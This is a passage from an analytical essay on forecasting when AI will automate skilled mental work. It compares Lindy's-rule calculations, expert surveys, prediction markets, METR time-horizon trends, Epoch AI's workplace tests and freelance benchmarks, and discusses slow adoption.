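| Within | Lindy's rule: at least one | One per nine years: at least one | One per nine years: at least two | Doubled rate: at least one | Doubled rate: at least two |
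|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 28% | 4.5% | 49% | 14% |
| 10 years | 53% | 67% | 31% | 89% | 65% |
| 30 years | 77% | 96% | 85% | over 99% | 99% |

The two methods agree about the next few years and disagree about the long run. After 30 years, Lindy's rule still leaves a 23 per cent chance that no advance has come, compared with 4 per cent at the constant rate. The reason is that the constant-rate calculation treats the rate as known. Lindy's rule gives the same result as averaging over many possible rates, with high rates getting less weight because nine years have passed without an advance:

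$$\int_0^\infty 9e^{-9h}\, e^{-ht}\, dh = \frac{9}{9+t}$$

Averaged in this way, the chance of at least $k$ advances in $t$ years works out as

$$\left(\frac{t}{T+t}\right)^k$$

For two advances in three years this is $(1/4)^2$, or about 6 per cent.

Not knowing the rate of discovery makes extreme confidence very hard to justify. Suppose Bouchard's six problems need six separate advances, each as rare as the transformer. If the rate is known to be one every nine years, the chance of all six within seven years is about 1 in 6,000, which would support her figure of well below 1 in 1,000. If the rate is unknown, the chance is $(7/16)^6$, or about 1 in 140, which is far too high to support her figure.

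### Which advance, and how many

Alexander's estimate depends heavily on which advance he starts counting from. He lists several other landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, and the same formula gives a different answer for each.

| Last advance | Years since | Median wait | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 8 months |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 4 years | 16 months |
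| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | about 5 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 59 years | about 20 years |

These answers are consistent because smaller advances come more often than larger ones. Choosing a row requires deciding how large the missing idea is, which again raises the question of what counts as a breakthrough. Yann LeCun thinks AGI can still use deep learning but will need something other than LLMs, so 2017 is a natural starting point for him. Gary Marcus thinks AGI will combine deep learning with something else, which may call for an earlier starting point and a longer wait.

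The assumption that the present is a random point is also doubtful. Alexander's list leaves 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Someone applying the rule would have expected the next advance too early during the first half of that gap and too late during the second. The median forecast lengthens as the wait goes on, so in 2009, a year before the advance came, it would have been another 42 years.

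After one advance has begun to produce results, people tend to ask when the next will come, so the timing of the question isn't random. They may also not know that the next advance has already happened. Few people in 2017 could have known how much the transformer would matter. If somebody published the missing idea last year, forecasters may still be measuring the wait from the wrong date.

The next great advance may also be one that AGI doesn't need. It might help robots or make video cheaper to generate without helping machines learn on the job. If only one great advance in three is of the kind AGI needs, the rate of useful advances is a third of the overall rate, and both methods give only about a 10 per cent chance of one within three years. Alexander's argument works best for someone who thinks that whatever replaces LLMs will be enough for AGI.

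The number of missing ideas makes an even larger difference. Hassabis thinks one or two may be enough, while Bouchard lists six problems. Russell named four in the getAbstract interview:

- real understanding of language
- the ability of a system to direct its own thinking
- learning that builds on earlier concepts
- reasoning and planning over long periods

With the rate unknown and $T = 9$, the median wait is nine years for one advance, 22 for two, 48 for four and 73 for six. These figures assume that every item is an idea as large as the transformer, which is unlikely. Some of the problems overlap, and ordinary improvements may solve others. Reasoning models, which can be classed as either a new idea or an ordinary improvement, have made real progress on directing their own thinking since Russell drew up his list. Much of the uncertainty about the date therefore comes from premise 4, on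 how much is missing, rather than from anything peculiar to discovery.

### Counting research instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which ten do. Tom Davidson took this into account in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He wanted to set a probability for AGI before looking at how capable current systems are. He defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

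Davidson treated the history of the field since 1956 as a series of failed attempts. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/p_1}$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that a reasonable person would have given to the very first attempt. Suppose that each year is one attempt and $p_1$ is 1 in 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 364, and the chance of success by 2036 was about 4 per cent. Lindy's rule would have given 20 per cent. The difference comes from the assumption that AGI was always going to be hard, so that 64 years of failure shouldn't surprise anybody and reveal little about the rate.

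The chance is higher when it is calculated from research effort instead of years, because the field now does far more research in a year than it did in its early days. Davidson's central estimate was about 8 per cent by 2036. That figure is no longer a sensible forecast by itself, since it leaves out everything that systems have learned to do. It is still a useful check on anyone who claims near-certainty before considering that evidence.

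The same change greatly shortens Alexander's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort has doubled every five years since 2017 and continues to do so. The field will then do as much research in the next four years as in the last nine. The median wait for an advance like the transformer falls from nine years to just under four, and the chance that one comes within three years rises from 25 to 42 per cent.

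But a given amount of research may also achieve less as the easy ideas run out. Alexander thinks this has roughly cancelled the growth in the number of researchers, so the time between advances has stayed about the same. If so, years are the right unit after all. He expects progress to speed up because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves, so he regards his estimate as an upper bound on the wait. The estimate could just as well be too short if the remaining ideas turn out to be much harder than the earlier ones.

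### Multiplying ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a far lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for a contest, also run by Open Philanthropy, that defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They include physical work and require large-scale use by 2043, so their standard is much higher than the automation of most skilled mental work. They list ten things that must happen and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones happen.

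| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
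| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always produce a low number, and they name two ways the result could be misleading. First, there may be routes to the goal that don't require all ten steps. They try to allow for this by describing the steps in general terms. Second, a forecaster may forget that each step becomes easier or harder once the earlier ones have happened. To avoid this, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's does, but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation.

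The result is still very sensitive to slight pessimism about each condition. Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58 per cent. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance, the combined probability would be 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it would be 35 per cent. They consider the probabilities needed to get above 10 per cent unreasonably high, but for a condition such as war or regulation, nobody has good evidence on whether 70 or 90 per cent is more accurate.

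The running-cost condition lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second, and they think AGI will probably need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. If skilled mental work needs far less computation than a whole brain performs, their 16 per cent estimate for this condition is much too low. Raising it to 80 per cent would lift the total to 2 per cent.

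They are fairly optimistic about discovery itself. They call the chance of inventing the algorithms by 2043 "hard to say" but estimate it at 60 per cent. By coincidence, Lindy's rule gave almost the same figure in 2023 for two more advances as large as the transformer within twenty years, since $(20/26)^2 \approx 0.59$. In their calculation, the need for new ideas makes AGI only about four times less likely, even including the condition about fast learning, while all ten conditions together make it 250 times less likely. The rest of the reduction comes from forecasts about chips, robots, prices, governments and wars, many of which depend on future knowledge just as much as the algorithms do.

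## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nobody can score Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast until 2043, but other people have been forecasting AI for long enough to leave a record. If premise 5 is right, that record should show forecasters often being wrong about which problem machines will solve next, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has solved it. Their errors should also go both ways, with some advances arriving years earlier than forecast and others years later. Errors that nearly all go one way would suggest a less fundamental problem, since other people can correct for a forecaster who is always too cautious.

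### Asking AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third. The survey's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether firms would use them. In a separate question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

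Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

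| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 18 years in about two and a half. A sensible forecast shouldn't drift in a direction that the forecaster can foresee. If $p_t$ is the probability someone gives today and $p_{t+1}$ the one they will give next year, then

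$$p_t = E_t[\,p_{t+1}\,]$$

because anyone who expects to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident now. Two large moves in the same direction don't prove that the researchers broke this rule, since the news may really have surprised them twice. But the pattern looks more like people catching up with events than like random error.

The latest round has some weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 per cent of recipients replied. According to Portfolio, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The results appeared in September 2026, but the 2042 date does not reflect developments in AI during 2025 or 2026.

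### All tasks or all occupations

In every survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every job has been decades later than the date for every task. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest round. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. The question about occupations follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs machines will take over. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupations", or imagine firms actually replacing their staff, despite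 instructions not to.

When they named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under "computer and mathematical" work, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. AI researchers thus often chose work close to their own, where models have since advanced fastest.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. The 2023 survey asked half of its respondents in how many years HLMI would reach given probabilities, and asked the rest how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years. The first format put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* adds that taking the median of the individual curves instead of their average would also change the results substantially.

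A date from these surveys can therefore be decades off for reasons unrelated to breakthroughs. Many respondents probably had no date in mind until somebody asked for one. That is good evidence that typical AI researchers don't know when HLMI will come, but premise 5 is the stronger claim that nobody could know.

### Grading the same milestones twice

The surveys also ask about narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. By his count, the 2016 respondents had expected six milestones too early and six too late, the balance that well-calibrated 50% forecasts should produce. They had even picked 2023 as the year AI would write a good high-school history essay.

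Then he graded the 2022 survey, which asked different people the same questions. Nine milestones came sooner than the respondents forecast, and none came on time or later. Eight of them came earlier than the respondents had thought at all likely. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this to happen in 2027.

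The contrast is partly due to when he graded the forecasts. Every forecast in the 2022 survey was for 2024 or later, so in June 2023 a milestone could be ahead of schedule or still pending, but not yet late.

His count for 2016 also depends on how borderline cases are graded. In his table, eight forecasts were too early, or five if misses of a year or less are excluded. He also marks two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as reached in grading the 2016 survey but not in grading the 2022 one. Without those two, four milestones came ahead of the 2016 forecasts instead of six.

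The 2022 respondents still made large errors. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, and they had expected these to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that many of them, instead of predicting a date, chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible problem and would have chosen much the same number in any year. The data show half of this effect, since choosing the same number each time would have moved the typical forecast six years later in the six years between surveys, and it moved three.

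The best evidence for premise 5 in his review is that the 2022 respondents were poor at predicting which milestones would come first. The correlation between the milestones they expected soonest and the ones that machines actually reached was only 0.1 to 0.2. They put the video game Angry Birds first, and machines still hadn't beaten it when he wrote.

Later events suggest similar but larger errors. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by 2045. In 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model. If even one of them meets that standard, the forecast was nearly two decades too late. The 2016 respondents erred in the other direction when they expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021. No machine had done so by 2023, and in October 2026 Yann LeCun said that there was still no robot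 that matched a ten-year-old.

The errors go both ways, as premise 5 predicts, but they follow a pattern. AI has tended to progress faster than forecast on work done in text or code, and slower than forecast on physical work. Somebody who noticed this in 2023 could have made better forecasts without knowing anything about the next breakthrough.

### Forecasters who keep score

We might expect people who forecast regularly to do better than researchers who answer one survey. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives more weight to users whose earlier forecasts came true. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before, but their advantage was about 30 per cent smaller on AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site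 may have harder questions about it. Either way, the forecasts were informative, mostly about events a month or a year ahead.

The same site did much worse at forecasting the date of general AI. Its easier question is when one system will be able to pass a university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, converse like a person and explain its choices. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find, and fell again in April 2022 when Google published a larger model of the same kind. The forecast hardly changed after the release of ChatGPT.

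Since then, the forecast date for this question, which Metaculus calls "weakly general AI", has moved somewhat later. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028, and October 2032 for a harder version. Forecasters who expected a system to pass the easier test by the middle of the decade were too optimistic, although models have improved enormously. The question's terms may explain part of the delay, since a single system must pass every part of the test and somebody must organise it.

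The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

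The "if" makes a difference that headlines tend to drop. Combining the two answers gives a chance by 2050 of about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

and the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. The middle half of the experts' conditional forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, so they are far from claiming to know the year.

These dates may be too late. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the median expert had expected about two in 2026.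 According to a footnote to the results, earlier models had already solved three between them.

Other records show a similar pattern. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models did much better on three well-known benchmarks than the participants had expected, and that the superforecasters underestimated them most.

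Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60 and the corrected result was 72.6. The forecast for the cybersecurity test Cybench was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath forecast would be unlikely to come so close if the next year's progress were as unpredictable as premise 5 suggests. But a benchmark score a year ahead depends mostly on methods that already exist, so it is relatively easy to forecast.

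Agreement between different kinds of forecast is weaker support than it may appear, because forecasters read the same news and often revise their forecasts after the same striking AI releases. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They regard these methods as independent and so think the shared movement strengthens the signal. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against the event.

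A researcher can accept premise 4, that AI needs a breakthrough, and still expect AGI soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 52.4 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental discovery, and 66 per cent thought it already existed or would within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent held both views. The poll is too small to support firm conclusions about the field, and its question differed from the AAAI survey's.

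### Forecasts that came too early

The underestimates above come mostly from surveys and tournaments. Company leaders and famous researchers have often made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. All four predicted progress too soon. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists unnecessary by 2021, and Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The other two were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions and names no author, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Three of the four men run AI companies and gain from high expectations.

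Forecasts about self-driving cars are the best-known failure of this kind. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service by 2021. It didn't, and in 2022 it closed the company developing the technology. By then Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver, but only in limited areas. The forecasters were right that a car could drive itself, but they underestimated how long it would take to make one reliable in rare, unfamiliar situations.

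Nobody can be sure whether this delay was due to a missing idea or to the amount of ordinary engineering required. It does show that a convincing demonstration is of little help in predicting when a dependable product will arrive, though a chart of measured progress might have helped more.

### Extending the trend

The main alternative to asking people for a date is to extrapolate from measured progress. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made an early forecast of this kind by extending trends in the price of computing and in spending on it to the point where someone could afford to train a system with as much computing power as a brain. In 2020, her median forecast for AI that could do everything as well as people was 2052. Two years later it was 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her and partly because she had changed her cost estimates and slightly lowered the standard the AI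 had to meet. Alexander was disappointed, because he had hoped that an explicit model would keep the forecast from shifting with the year's news.

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do. If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

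Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, also shows an acceleration. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to 166 by September 2026, one point below the real figure. Few of the surveys have come so close, though only the nine months after December 2025 were a true forecast, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work.

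Alexander now bases his forecast mainly on METR's trend. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He accepts that progress may stall, for instance if notes can't make up for AI's lack of continual learning.

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to expect progress to slow sharply, though they may not put it that way. In spring 2026, when METR's 80 per cent horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. The median date for eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so progress would have to slow to roughly one doubling every three years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey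 closed. At one doubling every seven months from there, the horizon would reach eight hours early in 2027.

Whether to trust a trend depends on what has been producing it. Suppose that useful ideas arrive independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and that all are equally valuable. The number that arrive in $t$ years then typically differs from the expected number by a proportion of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda t}}$$

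If progress came from fifty small ideas a year, two years of progress would usually fall within about 10 per cent of the trend. If it came from one great idea every nine years, the rate the Lindy estimate uses for the transformer, the typical deviation would be twice the expected progress, and the trend would be useless over so short a period. The case for extending trends is therefore strong only if progress comes mostly from ordinary improvements rather than rare discoveries.

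The arrival of reasoning models tests how a larger idea affects the trend. Extrapolating from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes with a doubling every seven months would have given a forecast of about an hour for August 2025. The real figure was three and a half times as long. At a seven-month doubling time, that put the forecast only about a year behind. If reasoning models were a breakthrough, extrapolating the trend through it produced a modest error. The timing matches only loosely, though, since Epoch AI dates its acceleration to April 2024 and OpenAI didn't release o1 until September.

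A sceptic can answer that the trend has not met a barrier yet. Measurements taken before a barrier look the same as measurements where there is none, and these benchmarks consist mainly of short tasks with checkable results. A model can progress from three-minute tasks to tasks of several hours without ever having to learn on the job. The objection is fair, but it can't be tested unless the sceptic says where the barrier lies. Tasks that last for weeks and depend on accumulated experience are a reasonable place to put it.

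METR's measurements do not extend to that point. In May 2026 it could estimate only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, the limit of its current tasks. The shorter estimates also depend on the method. The estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes until METR changed its tasks in January, and a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, which would be complete around the end of 2027 at the rate since 2024, or early in 2030 at the rate since 2019. Nobody has yet measured whether either rate holds for tasks longer than two working days.

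## What follows for the timing of automation

If premise 5 is right and nobody can predict when the missing ideas will arrive, the date of automation is unknown only for work that needs those ideas. Machines could take over the rest without any new discovery, at a pace that depends on engineering, prices and firms' decisions. So the last step of the argument depends on how much skilled work needs abilities that AI lacks.

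A job usually includes some tasks that can't be automated without a research breakthrough and others that can. An accountant who has worked for the same client for ten years relies on memory of a kind that no model can build up, but she also spends hours reconciling figures, which anybody with the files could do.

### One analyst's job, task by task

Epoch AI has tested AI systems on the work of its own staff. Anson Ho, a researcher there, began in February 2026 with a few of his own tasks, and the systems failed all of them. One task was to copy an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the agent had serious trouble with the footnotes. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could do that whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50 per cent chance by mid-2028.

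In a larger test that followed in October, six models received 11 tasks from five areas of the organisation's work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that staff apply to each other's work. That still counts as failure, because somebody would have had to reject or revise the output of every task.

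The results suggest a rough division of a research analyst's work. The spreadsheet row uses OpenAI's own figure, which comes from a different test and was taken from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

| Task | What the best systems can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make a basic chart | Mostly alone | Usually acceptable at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped it from the test and partly automated it |
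| Write code or analyse data for a defined question | Under review | Among the models' best results, but not reliably up to standard |
| Find figures in spreadsheets and reports | Under review | Right on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions |
| Suggest directions for research | Under review | Promising ideas, but weak plans for testing them |
| Design a graphic in the house style | Not well enough | Cluttered, despite many examples to copy |
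| Run a pilot experiment and interpret it | Not well enough | A fault in the set-up reported as a finding |

In the pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models. An analyst who made this mistake would have missed what the problem required, and premise 2 is about that kind of failure.

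Nobody knows whether fixing the problem takes a new idea. A second model told to look for faults in the set-up might have caught this instance, but the next generation of models did not solve the general problem. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and none met the standard for employees.

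A job that no machine can do may still lose most of its hours to machines. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst spends 15 per cent of her time on tasks from the first group, 55 per cent on tasks that take her half as long with AI, and 30 per cent on tasks where AI is no help. She then needs

$$0 + \tfrac12 \times 55 + 30 = 57.5$$

per cent of her former time, and can do the work of 1.7 people. If the models later become reliable enough to do the middle group alone, only 30 per cent of her hours remain, although they have learned nothing that the last group requires.

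The argument's conclusion can therefore be read in two ways. If "most skilled mental work" means most of the hours, ordinary improvements in reliability might be enough to automate it. If it means most whole jobs, a missing ability can hold up automation even where people use it for only an hour a day. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

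### Complete projects for paying clients

Epoch AI's test covers a single employer, while the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) covers 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan, and a professional has already been paid to do each one. Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's version at least as good.

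When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5 per cent. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so chance can't explain the rise. Part of it came from a better harness, in which a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would and the first agent revised it. An employer could use the same arrangement, so the rise counts as progress towards automation even if the model itself accounts for only part of it.

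The freelance projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* should suit present systems well. None of them needs physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client. Each comes with a written brief and all the files, so a lack of continual learning should matter little. Fable 5 still fell short on 84 per cent of them. Much of the shortfall must therefore have other causes, and some of those are shrinking fast.

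A high score on the index would not be conclusive either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful in practice, but they consider the index's projects too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

The index also gives a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Those forecasts assume that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer, but on the index, AI's success did not fall as human working time rose. Models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes to finish some that take people a long time. So even if the time horizon reaches a working year by 2030, a design studio couldn't infer from that when AI will be able to do its projects.

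### What it costs to check the work

A client who uses an agent has to find out whether the result is good. Let $p$ be the chance that it is, and let checking take a share $v$ of the time a person would need to do the project. If the client discards a bad result and starts again, the human time per project, as a share of the original, is

$$v + (1-p)$$

The agent saves time only when $p$ is greater than $v$. At Fable 5's 15.8 per cent, checking a project that takes a freelancer 11.5 hours (the median for the index) would have to take less than 1.8 hours. The threshold is less strict if part of a failed draft is worth keeping.

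Another AI can't yet check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted it to match human judgements of earlier models' projects, and then tried it on newer models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. Even if it accepted every good project, people would have rejected about two-thirds of the ones it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model the client had ordered. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

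Computing costs could also give clients good reason to hire a person. Each attempt by Fable 5 had a budget of $150, and the median project had paid its freelancer $200. Only about one attempt in six succeeds, so each acceptable project would cost about $950 if every attempt used its full budget. Most attempts cost less than the full budget.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates from the work of the company's research staff, where tasks are less tidy than on a benchmark. The share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows.

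| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In May, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its own tasks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the tasks of two to four hours. The models and the work were different, but a gap this large suggests that test scores greatly overstate how well agents perform on the job. Naam reaches the same conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures published by OpenAI and Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend implied.

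Growth at lower success rates looks different. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. The tests seem to have greatly overstated the agents' ability, and overstated how fast it was improving by less.

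Agents do not always succeed more often at work that is easier to check. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Such code is easier to test than most writing, yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 69 per cent for communication tasks. A sceptic who says that AI works well only where something checks its steps has to explain these figures, although the estimates are OpenAI's own and the kinds of task may differ in length and difficulty.

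### Slow adoption

Sometimes AI can do a task but nobody uses it, so a delay in automation doesn't always mean that a research breakthrough is missing. Epoch AI's charts are a simple case in which ability was the obstacle. The organisation had every reason to automate them, and began to do so once a model was good enough. A hospital or a bank might take years to start using a model that was good enough, because of regulation, liability and the work of reorganising.

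Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute about how long adoption takes. Those who expect it to be slow cite electricity, which took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity because factories had to reorganize to use it. Others expect very capable systems to adapt themselves to each firm and remove many of the obstacles. Future systems may do this, but they would need to learn how each firm works, and continual learning is one of the abilities AI still lacks.

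AI use has spread quickly, but profits have lagged behind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the international safety report, count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and say that people adopted AI faster than the personal computer. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

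Software shows how a large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent. Suppose that coding makes up a share $f$ of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

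$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when $f$ is about 0.36. If coding is about 36 per cent of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. This is only one possible explanation, because more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work and some of the extra code may be worth little. Still, forecasts based on coding scores alone will predict too much automation too early.

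People's impressions of their own productivity are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is a reason to distrust any survey that asks workers how much AI helps them.

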